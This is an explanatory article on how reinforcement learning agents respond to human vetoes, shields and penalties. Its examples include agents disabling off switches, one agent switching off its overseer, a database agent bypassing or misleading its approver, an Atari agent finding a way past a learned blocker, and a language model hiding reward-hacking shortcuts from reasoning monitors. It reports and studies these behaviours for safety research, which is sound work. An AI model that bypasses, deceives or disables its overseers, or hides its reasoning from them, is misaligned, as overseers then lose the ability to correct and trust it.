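Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Q-learning uses the target above. There are two versions of Sarsa, which differ in where the next action in the target comes from:

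$$\text{virtual: } a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s') \qquad\qquad \text{empirical: } a' \sim P_A(\cdot \mid \pi, s')$$

Virtual Sarsa works like Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version, while empirical Sarsa uses the action that got through the gate. The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those that earn more total reward. It makes no assumption about how the environment works, so any effect the gate has on that total influences what it learns.

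Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to steer towards states with a weaker gate an adversarial state incentive, and the incentive to get past the gate in the present step an adversarial policy incentive. Either can exist only if the gate's rule affects the reward along two paths, one that goes through the policy that training chooses in response to the rule and one that does not. The agent has a policy incentive if the two paths meet before the policy has affected any state, and a state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

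| Algorithm | What it assumes about the gate | State incentive | Policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No gate, now or later | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | No gate, now or later | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | No gate now, but a gate later | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing | Yes | Yes |

Empirical Sarsa accounts for the gate when it estimates the future, but it chooses between actions by comparing their values as if each were certain to go ahead. For some gates, no policy satisfies both rules.

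Kenton and colleagues later corrected the diagram behind this analysis, which could be read as showing that the agent observes what the gate does before choosing each action. They also argue that such diagrams are reliable only if the rules for everything except the agent's decisions stay fixed when the agent's policy changes. A human approver may well break that condition, for instance by becoming more lenient with an agent that has behaved well for months.

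### A supervisor that tests the agent in simulation

To see these differences in practice, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment in which the agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one. One time in ten, it gets the other task. Completing the task as intended earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point more in either case. Aborting loses 3 points.

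Whenever the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor first runs the agent's policy on the simulated task. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and each algorithm ended with the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the scores and the one-in-ten chance of getting the other task.

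| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Proposes to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Proposes to exploit, and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour, for comparison | Real | Completes the task | Completes the task | 1.8 |

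Q-learning does badly because, when the agent proposes to exploit the flaw and the supervisor aborts, the 3-point loss lowers the value of aborting rather than the value of exploiting. The value of exploiting stays at 3, the reward the agent got when the supervisor let it through. Q-learning therefore values choosing the real task at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 and keeps choosing it, although it averages −2.6. The agent started with the intended behaviour and learned behaviour that scores much lower.

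Empirical Sarsa does include the supervisor in its estimate of what follows the first choice. It values the real task at −2.6 and the simulated one at 0.6, so it chooses the simulated task, where no supervisor will stop it. This is the state incentive. If it ends up in the real task anyway, it still proposes to exploit the flaw, because at that point it assumes its action will go ahead.

Only evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw when acting in reality. They needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms. Langlois and Everitt compare the result to a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until misbehaving becomes worthwhile. But the search kept this policy because it scored well, and the policy is only a table of preferences for three situations, with no plan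 and no representation of a supervisor.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four algorithms here, despite their low scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. That is useful while designers are still correcting the reward, but would be less so in a finished product, where the supervisor would have to abort nine tasks in ten.

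### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests whether an agent will disable its off switch. The agent has to cross a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point for every step. Its path runs through a corridor cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption. Pressing it adds a few steps to the path but guarantees that the agent can reach the goal. An interrupted episode scores −100, so an agent that ignores the button averages less than −25.

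Leike and colleagues trained A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, and Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on this task. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to the interruption, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts, but only after the researchers made a small change to their code. When the agent proposes to move left in the corridor cell, the interruption makes it move up into a wall instead. The change ensured that Rainbow learned from the move it made, up, rather than the one it proposed. If the move had been recorded as left, Rainbow would have learned that moving left there gets it stuck, and pressing the button would have become valuable.

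In the second test, an agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to some gold. The whisky is worth 5 points and the gold 50, but after drinking, the agent acts at random most of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues gave it Sarsa's update rule instead, it learned to go round the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of the two tests, and none behaved well on both. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

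The two failures have the same cause. The whisky is formally also a gate, since it replaces the agent's proposed action with a random one. An algorithm that assumes its actions will always go ahead ignores both the off switch and anything else that would stop it from carrying out its plans, including damage to itself. A robot trained this way might overload a motor for a small gain, because its estimates assume that the motor will still work afterwards. Ignoring intended interruptions has a drawback too. Orseau and Armstrong note that a robot that operators switch off every night at two should prepare by leaving its work in a sensible state, and they think this may require a completely different solution.

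These results show that the difference depends on whether an algorithm makes its estimates as if future actions will go ahead as proposed. Leike and colleagues had attributed it to whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. Their explanation fails because Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores the off switch.

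Small technical choices can change whether the agent learns to avoid a veto. Rainbow normally adds up the rewards from several real steps before it relies on an estimate. Leike and colleagues reduced this to a single step, because with three steps the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The extra rewards reflected how drinking changed the agent's later actions, and by the same reasoning they could also reflect the effects of an off switch.

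### The action in the training record

Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both tests by choosing which action to record. For the off switch, they record the action that was executed, so that Q-learning ignores the interruption. For the whisky, they record the action the agent proposed, which treats the whisky's effects as part of the environment. But Langlois and Everitt point out that designers must know in advance which kind of interference they are dealing with. Recording the proposed action accounts for the gate only if the gate responds to what the agent proposes in the current state, so it can't account for a supervisor that tests the policy on another task.

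Whether the agent that maintains a database learns to avoid the veto can depend on how the record lists refusals. A successful risky repair earns 10 points, and the approver allows it 60% of the time. Influencing the approver loses 2 points and bypassing the approver loses 3. If the record lists a refusal under the proposed repair, simply asking is worth 6, while influence and bypass are each worth 7. If the record instead lists every refusal as "no repair" and the algorithm is Q-learning, refusals lower the value of doing nothing and leave the value of the risky repair at 10. The agent then simply asks, because asking appears to be worth 10, influence 8 and bypass 7.

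But the same agent would also ignore the safe repair, which earns 6.8, because the risky one appears to be worth 10. Refusals would not teach it to switch, so it would keep proposing the risky repair, have 40% of its requests refused and earn 6 on average.

Only some algorithms give designers this choice. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which studies filters that correct a robot's unsafe actions, explains that algorithms that learn from their own current policy must store the proposed action. Algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour can store either the proposed action or the corrected one, which treats the filter as an expert to imitate.

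### Learning to rely on the gate

In the cases so far, a blocked action leads to little or no reward, so the agent has a reason to avoid the gate. A gate that replaces a bad action with a good one may have the opposite effect, because the agent can get more reward by letting the gate correct its actions.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested whether 880 trained agents depended on a program that replaced any action that would break a safety rule, such as a speed limit for a spacecraft approaching another. In one set of runs, the agents learned to dock in two dimensions with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, and received no penalty for being corrected. They succeeded 92% of the time with the program on and 34% with it off.

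Other agents showed little or no dependence. A pendulum controller trained in the same way always succeeded with or without the gate, and agents that docked in three dimensions succeeded 50% of the time with it and 44% without it. On the same task, some runs produced dependent agents and others did not, apparently by chance. Dependence was more common with PPO than with the other algorithm tested, which can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. Recording the corrected action instead of the proposed one didn't prevent dependence. Agents trained that way also did worse in two-dimensional docking once the gate was off.

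*Learning When to Act* (2026) deliberately uses a gate when training a controller that chooses both a control signal and how long to wait before the next one. Training with the gate found strategies with longer waits, which the reward alone could not produce. Without the gate, the agent needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode. This is useful if the gate always works, but the policy has clearly adapted to the gate's presence.

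Suppose a gate reduces any proposed speed above 10 metres per second to exactly 10. Proposals of 11 and 50 then produce the same speed and the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by proposing 10 instead. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and show that it can leave a policy permanently proposing forbidden actions. Designers often respond by adding a penalty for each correction, which puts the veto partly inside the reward.

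An agent that relies on the approver has an incentive to keep the veto working, unlike one that tries to bypass it, but it may make careless proposals and leave the approver to catch the mistakes. If the approver is tired or absent, the mistakes go through.

### What this implies for language-model agents

Developers usually train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and its relatives. These make an output more probable if it led to a better result than expected. When there is a gate, the update has the form

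$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\hat{A}\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{proposed}} \mid s)\,\big]$$

The gradient means the same thing here as in COACH. The advantage $\hat{A}$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected, after the gate has allowed or blocked the proposed action. When the gate blocks a proposal, training therefore attributes the consequences of the refusal to that proposal.

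Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for one common group of policy-gradient algorithms that includes A2C, treating the gate as part of the agent gives the same updates at every step as treating it as part of the environment, so changing the view does not help. Their analysis omits PPO, but Hamilton and colleagues' PPO agents also stored the proposed action with the reward earned after the gate, except where the researchers deliberately replaced that action.

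A language-model agent might propose a command that deletes a file. If an approver refuses the command and the task fails, the low score makes the agent less likely to propose it in similar situations. If the agent deletes the file without going through the approver in another attempt and the task succeeds, the high score makes it more likely to use that route again. A model trained this way with the veto active should therefore learn about the veto and acquire the incentives that a return-maximising agent has to influence or bypass the approver.

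This is an inference from the update rule, not a result about language models. The experiments behind it used small grids, pendulums and simulated vehicles. The off-switch test is probably the most relevant, because A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button.

The database example shows how the incentive would affect a training update. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the model asks for approval in five of ten attempts, of which three succeed with 10 points and two end in a refusal with 0. In the other five, it bypasses the approver and scores 7 each time. Asking scores 6 on average, below the group's average of 6.5, so training makes asking less likely and bypass more likely, even though the best individual scores came from asking.

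Developers might try leaving the two refused attempts out of the data. The remaining eight average about 8.1, so asking now looks better than bypassing the approver. But because only approved requests remain, the risky repair would also look better than the safe one, however often the approver refused it. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes is likely to introduce some bias.

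An experiment by Langlois and Everitt is a reason for caution about the inference. They also tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The gate reversed the agent's preferences, so the actions it favoured least were the most likely to go ahead. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa favoured the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE divided its preference almost equally between the best two actions and earned −0.54, the lowest score. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

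That gate was unusual because it responded to the agent's whole set of probabilities rather than to the action it proposed. An approver who reads a command and says yes or no can be treated as part of the environment, so the ordinary theory of policy gradients applies. The inference is weaker for a supervisor that tests the model on separate tasks and uses the results to decide what to allow. If those tests never enter the training record, the update cannot directly link good behaviour in them to being allowed more later, although a model that can reason about its situation might make the link itself.

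The inference also requires the gate to be present during training. If developers train a model in a sandbox where every command runs, and add a permission prompt only at release, the model can't have learned anything about that prompt from its rewards. It may still have learned to work around other obstacles, such as missing files or failed commands, and a refusal can look much like one of those.

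## Is it better to penalise forbidden actions, block them, or do both?

Penalising forbidden actions is usually better than blocking them at teaching an agent to avoid them, but only blocking can stop the ones it still attempts. The experiments therefore mostly favour doing both where even a few forbidden actions would be unacceptable. They are weaker evidence about agents that can influence or bypass a human approver, because most of the agents tested could do neither. When an agent can do either, a penalty can teach it to hide forbidden actions instead of avoiding them.

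### A limit on objections

Suppose the company in the database example removes the gate. Every repair now goes ahead, and the system only records whether the approver objects. The trainers want as much reward as possible with objections to at most one repair in ten. This is a problem for constrained reinforcement learning, which looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

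Here $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, $c_t$ is a cost counted separately from the reward, and $d$ is the limit. In the example, each repair is a one-step episode, the cost is 1 for an objection and 0 otherwise, and $d = 0.1$.

The risky repair earns 10 points and draws an objection 40% of the time. The safe repair earns 6.8 points and never draws an objection. An agent that chooses the risky repair a quarter of the time has an objection rate of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which is exactly the limit, and earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6.8 = 7.6 points on average. Always choosing the safe repair would earn less, and always choosing the risky one would produce four times the permitted rate of objections. Constrained reinforcement learning problems often require this kind of randomising for the best result, whereas ordinary ones always have a best policy that doesn't randomise.

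Trainers commonly solve such problems with the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

$R$ is the total reward, $C$ is the total cost, and $\hat{C}$ is the cost the trainers recently measured. The policy learns to raise $L$, so $\lambda$ works like a veto penalty. This penalty rises while objections exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, at a speed set by $\eta$.

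In the example, the right penalty is 8 points per objection, because the risky repair is then worth 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 6.8, the same as the safe one. With a fixed penalty, the agent would always choose the risky repair at 7.9 and always choose the safe one at 8.1. The Lagrangian method gets the mixture by moving the penalty back and forth. If the agent responds immediately, objections are 0.3 above the limit when the penalty is just below 8, and 0.1 below the limit when it is just above 8. The penalty therefore rises three times as fast as it falls, and the agent spends a quarter of its training on the risky repair.

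That average is correct, but at any moment the agent may be choosing only one kind of repair. If the trainers stop at the wrong time, they could end up with an agent that draws objections to 40% of its repairs. They can reduce this problem by averaging over several versions of the policy or by changing the penalty slowly.

### Meeting the limit by influence

Suppose the agent can give up 2 points to write a misleading report, which lowers the objection rate for the risky repair from 0.4 to 0.1. It can then choose the risky repair every time and stay within the limit, earning 8 points instead of the 7.6 it could earn honestly. The company would see the same objection rate as before, even though the agent was making four times as many risky repairs, each just as dangerous.

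A penalty above 12 would make the agent prefer the safe repair to the misleading report. But the Lagrangian method would not keep the penalty that high. Safe repairs draw no objections, so the penalty would fall until the agent went back to misleading the approver. With these numbers, the best policy includes some misleading reports for every limit above 0 and below 0.4.

A limit of 0 rules out the misleading report, since it still draws some objections. If the agent could instead keep a repair from reaching the approver, it would earn 7 points after a 3-point loss, slightly more than for the safe repair, with no recorded objections. Tightening the limit can thus give the agent an incentive to bypass the approver instead of influencing them.

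### Shields

A limit on the average also allows some individual violations. In the honest mixture, one repair in ten goes ahead over the approver's objection. That may be tolerable for minor faults, but not if a single bad repair could destroy the company's records. *Learning When to Act* distinguishes constrained methods, which enforce safety only in expectation, from a gate that checks every action.

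Researchers often call such a gate a shield. Some shields remove unsafe actions from the agent's choices before it picks one. Others let the agent propose any action and correct it if it is unsafe. Hamilton and colleagues compared two shields of this second kind in their spacecraft docking tasks. A simplex gate hands control to a cautious backup controller when the agent is about to leave the safe region. An active set-invariance filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that keeps the agent safe.

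Both kinds of gate need a way to identify safe states. The designers can work out the safe region in advance, or the gate can simulate whether the backup controller could still recover after the proposed action. In the study, the simplex gate with a region worked out in advance gave the best training results. Hamilton and colleagues think this is partly because it intervenes late, which lets the agent try more actions.

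A designer who uses a gate to block actions also has to decide what happens after a block. The system might do nothing, carry out a fixed substitute or make the agent choose again. Choosing again can leave the agent stuck if the gate rejects every action, so the designer may have the gate always allow the action it rates least likely to be dangerous.

### Penalties and blocking in three Atari games

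In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) compared a penalty alone with a penalty plus a gate in three Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to stand for a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. A person could prevent any of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

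For about the first four hours, a researcher acted as the approver while the agent played at reduced speed. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the approver substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty instead of its usual reward. The team then trained a neural network to imitate these decisions, and the network acted as the approver for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed. Agents in the comparison group kept receiving penalties after the first phase, but nothing blocked their actions.

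Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The penalty alone prevented most of these, but the rate never seemed to settle at zero. With both the penalty and the gate, agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, they died about once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 200 for agents with no oversight. The gate didn't appear to hold back learning, and agents trained with it scored better than those trained with the penalty alone.

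Surprisingly, agents in Pong continued to cause catastrophes even though the penalty was larger than anything they could win in the game. Saunders and colleagues investigated by looking at the moves that the gate blocked. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted the forbidden move about 0.01 times per episode. The rate fell to 0.003 when they froze its learning, and to zero when they also made it always take its most probable action. Making it take its most probable action while it was still learning did not help.

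They concluded that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it stopped receiving penalties, and what it learned from the rest of the game gradually overwrote that avoidance. The probability it gave to a forbidden move varied from one in a billion to three in ten. It then had to cause another catastrophe to relearn the avoidance. A gate makes such lapses harmless, provided the gate stays on after the agent appears to have learned.

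The comparison was less fair in Space Invaders. The learning algorithm there reduced every reward or penalty to 1 point in size, so the penalty could not outweigh everything the agent might gain.

### When the blocker makes a mistake

Road Runner also shows that an agent can find a way past a gate that depends on a model. Agents can score higher in this game by deliberately dying and replaying the first level. An early version of the learned approver blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a variation that the approver did not recognise, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

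The researchers found mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the approver. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the approver. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The improved approver still missed some deaths.

The agent found the variation by trial and error, much as Uesato and colleagues' agents learned to escape a tampering detector that was only part of the reward. In Pong, by contrast, the approver stopped several new agents from causing any catastrophes, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A paddle near the bottom of the screen is much easier to recognise than every way of dying in Road Runner.

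Adding a penalty to a gate gives limited extra protection when the same approver controls both. In the experiment, one approver decided which actions to block and which to penalise, so a dangerous action it missed was neither blocked nor penalised. Two separate approvers would probably give more protection, though they might make similar mistakes if they had learned from the same examples.

A good penalty can also make it harder to train the approver, because the approver needs examples of forbidden actions. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

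$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person takes to judge one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the model needs to see, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which makes about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples would then have taken about 110 days. The team suggests sending out agents that look for catastrophes early on, or asking the person only about unfamiliar situations. An agent that asks for help selectively must recognise every new danger, however, or the person will be absent when it matters.

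### An adjustable penalty against an override

*Learning When to Act* more recently compares a Lagrangian penalty with a hard override. Its agents control a machine and choose how long to wait before the next control signal. Both methods use the same one-step prediction to decide whether an action is unsafe. The Lagrangian method subtracts $\lambda_t c_k$ from the reward and adjusts $\lambda_t$ during training. The override replaces the unsafe action and subtracts 100 points, so it combines a gate with a penalty.

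On a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simplified quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), the Lagrangian agents' waits were 21% to 52% shorter than those of the agents with the override. The best Lagrangian agents had hard safety violation rates of up to 35%, with the highest on the quadrotor. The agents with the override had no such violations, by design, so the difference in waiting times is more informative. It suggests that agents can learn a more ambitious strategy, with longer waits, when something else prevents the worst mistakes.

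The Lagrangian agents had become worse by the end of training. Their average violation rate on the pendulum was 43%, with a standard deviation of 49 points between runs, so some runs must have violated the constraint far more than others. An adjustable penalty could produce this spread if it left the policy either within the limit or over it, but the paper reports only that the penalty failed to enforce the constraint.

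The advantage disappeared on a more realistic quadrotor model with 12 state variables. With a different learning algorithm, the Lagrangian agent had no hard violations and waited slightly longer than the agent trained with the override. The override never activated during the tests. *Learning When to Act* credits the algorithm, which kept the policy away from the limit by encouraging varied actions. This makes it more likely that the earlier failures came from how particular algorithms handle penalties than from an unavoidable fault of penalties themselves.

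PPO, which developers often use for language models, did badly even with the override. On the pendulum, it either asked for control signals as often as possible or kept triggering the gate. The paper suggests that algorithms that store and reuse old experience learn more easily from rare, very large penalties. PPO mainly learns from recent attempts, so it may see too few of these penalties to learn from them.

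### Removing the gate after training

Neither of these experiments separates the effect of blocking an action from the effect of penalising it, because the gated agents received penalties too. Hamilton and colleagues separated the two effects by training 880 agents, some with neither a gate nor a penalty, some with only one of them and some with both. They then tested each agent with the gate on and with it off.

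The penalties for triggering the gate were small. In the docking task, an agent earned 1 point for docking and lost 0.001 for each step on which the gate corrected it. Agents without a gate lost at least 0.1 for each step on which they broke the speed limit. The results below are for PPO in two-dimensional docking, with a simplex gate whose safe region the designers worked out in advance.

| Training | Docked with gate on | Docked with gate off | Steps that broke a safety rule with gate off |
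|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 47% | 51% |
| Penalty only | 67% | 68% | 0.2% |
| Gate only | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Gate and penalty | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |

The agents trained with an unpenalised gate learned to dock but relied on the gate to enforce the speed limit. While it was on, the gate corrected them on about 70% of their steps. Once it was removed, they still docked well but broke a safety rule on about two-thirds of their steps, more than agents that had never had a gate.

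Docking success depended on the gate when the gate used simulation to decide what was safe. Turning it off cut the success rate from 92% to 34% for unpenalised agents, but only from 73% to 46% for penalised agents. The penalty therefore reduced the dependence, but it also lowered success while the gate was on. In three dimensions, unpenalised agents docked only about half the time, while penalised agents docked 89% of the time with the gate and 92% without it.

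Agents trained with SAC, an algorithm that reuses old experience, almost never docked, but their rule-breaking followed a similar pattern. With the simplex gate from the table turned off, agents trained with the gate alone broke a rule on 62% of steps, compared with 6% for those trained with both the gate and the penalty and 2% for those trained with the penalty alone.

Across all their tasks, Hamilton and colleagues rank penalising forbidden actions without blocking them as most effective, followed by doing both. They recommend doing both when the agent must also be safe while it is learning. Their ranking mostly reflects how well an agent performs when its actions are not blocked. Saunders and colleagues focused on the number of catastrophes during training, so their results favour keeping the block in place.

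### Relying on the gate and getting round it

Depending on a gate is a different failure from bypassing it. A dependent agent does worse when the gate is missing, while an agent with an incentive to bypass the gate would do better. Hamilton and colleagues can detect dependence by turning the gate off and looking for a change. This test wouldn't reveal a successful bypass, because an agent that always got round the gate would behave the same with it on or off, just like an agent that never needed it.

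The database example shows why a remedy for dependence can increase the incentive for bypass. Suppose the gate comes back, but now carries out the safe repair after a refusal instead of leaving the database unrepaired. The agent then gets 10 points when the approver allows the risky repair and 6.8 otherwise, so simply asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6.8 = 8.72.

If $S$ is the value of the substitute action, the gains compared with asking become

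$$\text{influence: } (q-p)(R-S+\lambda)-c_I \qquad\qquad \text{bypass: } (1-p)(R-S+\lambda)-c_B$$

The agent now loses 3.2 points from a refusal instead of 10. When there is no penalty, that loss is too small to make influencing or bypassing the approver worthwhile.

| Agent's choice | No penalty | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe repair | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Risky repair, simply asking | 8.72 | 6.72 | 5.52 |
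| Risky repair with influence | 7.68 | 7.18 | 6.88 |
| Risky repair with bypass | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With no penalty for refusals, the agent always asks honestly, but it always proposes the risky repair and relies on the approver to catch the bad cases. The trainers might add a penalty to teach the agent to choose the safe repair itself, and any penalty above 4.8 would work if asking honestly were the only way to get the risky repair. But the agent can also influence or bypass the approver, so it switches from asking honestly to influencing at a penalty of about 3.5, and from influencing to bypassing at 6.8. The safe repair is not its best choice at any penalty.

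These numbers assume that the agent loses fairly few points through influence or bypass. If influence lost it 4 points and bypass lost it 5, a penalty above 4.8 would lead it to choose the safe repair. The spacecraft agents could not deceive or disable their gate at all, so the penalty could only teach them to fly more carefully. Their results are good evidence that penalties reduce dependence, but they don't show whether a penalty would be safe for an agent that can write to its approver or change the system it runs on.

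### Constraints for language models

Developers can train a chatbot under a constraint by using two learned models. One predicts how helpful people would find an answer, which sets the reward, and the other predicts how harmful they would find it, which sets the penalty. During training, the Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on the penalty to keep average predicted harm below a limit. Developers don't have to fix that weight in advance, but they still have to choose the limit, and the chatbot can learn to exploit mistakes in either model.

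The penalty for drifting from the starting model in reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same mathematical form. Its weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the model loses per unit of drift. In the antibiotics example, training with $\beta = 0.5$ raised agreement with the user's mistake from 30% to 76%. Trainers would have got the same result by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence to about 0.45. Such a limit restricts how much the model changes, whether its answers become better or more flattering.

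An average limit can be a particular problem for a chatbot with many users. Williams and colleagues trained a model that encouraged addictions only in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. If developers had limited harmful conversations to 2% of the total, that model could have met the limit while harming all of those users. Separate limits for different groups would help only if the developers knew which groups to look for. A filter that checks each answer doesn't have this weakness, though it can still miss harmful answers that look harmless.

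### A penalty on written reasoning

Unlike the Atari and spacecraft agents, language models also give approvers a written account of their reasoning. An approver can read it for signs that the model is about to take a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. One possible response is to penalise the model when such signs appear.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty meant for shortcuts accidentally also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

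The model did not take fewer shortcuts either, as far as Google could tell from its solutions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. An approver who read only the reasoning might have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

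Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26% rise, because the quoted passage doesn't give the equivalent figure for the comparison run, and training might have increased shortcuts even without the pressure.

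The effect resembles the misleading report in the database example, because training lowered the quantity that the approver could see while the forbidden behaviour continued. Training only had to make certain words less likely, which it could do without changing the solution, so it doesn't follow that the model intended to deceive anyone. Models may also differ in how easily they learn such habits. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still scores higher than all current models on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning.

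Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still penalise shortcuts they find in the solutions, which puts less direct pressure on the reasoning. The model may learn shortcuts that are harder to find in the solutions, but its reasoning is more likely to remain useful for finding them.

Replacing the penalty with a gate might not avoid the problem. If an approver reads the reasoning during training and blocks actions because of it, the blocked attempts earn less reward. A policy-gradient method would make the revealing words less likely, just as it would under an explicit penalty. Developers could add the gate after training, when refusals no longer change the model, but the model would have had no practice working with it.

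## Can an agent be made indifferent to a veto, or made to want it?

An agent that loses something whenever the approver says no has an incentive to influence or bypass the approver. Designers can try to remove that loss by compensating the agent for every refusal, or they can make the agent unsure what people want, so that a refusal gives it useful information. Compensation removes that incentive, but it also leaves the agent no reason to keep the veto working. An unsure agent does have a reason to keep the veto working, as long as it trusts the approver's judgement enough and its model of what people might want isn't badly wrong.

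### Paying the agent for a refusal

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed compensation in 2010 under the name utility indifference. In the database example, the trainers would credit a refused repair with the 10 points it would have earned, so asking is worth 10 whatever the approver decides. Influencing the approver still takes 2 points, which leaves 8, and bypassing the approver takes 3, which leaves 7. Because a refusal no longer changes the reward, the formulas for the gains from influence and bypass reduce to $-c_I$ and $-c_B$.

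Q-learning arrived at the same values by ignoring refusals. The drawback of both Q-learning and compensation is that the agent never learns from refusals to choose the safe repair.

### The shutdown button

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a more drastic veto, a button that shuts the agent down. It defines an agent as corrigible if it tolerates or assists people's attempts to correct it. Such an agent would not manipulate its programmers, would repair or at least report a broken shutdown button, and would make sure that people could also shut down any agents it built. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than a specification of everything people value.

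Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts once before its programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button and once after. They first consider giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from carrying on. If shutting down earns 4, the agent will give up some points to prevent the programmers from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 15, the agent benefits from getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

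*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates a case where the reward is too low. A "child" agent earns one reward for its own activity and another for serving requests for care, and a "mother" agent can interrupt it. With the paper's training settings, the child does better by switching the mother off when the care reward is below about 0.82 times the activity reward. When the activity reward was 6, the child frequently switched her off in all five runs of each set-up labelled "STOP", but almost never did so in the "correction" set-ups. The care reward would have to grow with the activity reward to prevent this.

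*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) goes to the opposite extreme and makes shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent escaped human control and reached its own off switch, it would shut itself down and do no further harm. The main difficulty is that an agent that can't reach the switch has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing it. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious. Even so, the design is more useful as a tripwire than as a way to get acceptable work out of an agent, since the agent gains nothing by proposing actions that people would allow.

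Utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutdown so that the agent expects the same total either way. Soares and colleagues write $U_N$ for the agent's normal utility, $U_S$ for a utility that rewards shutting down, and $a_1$ for the first action:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

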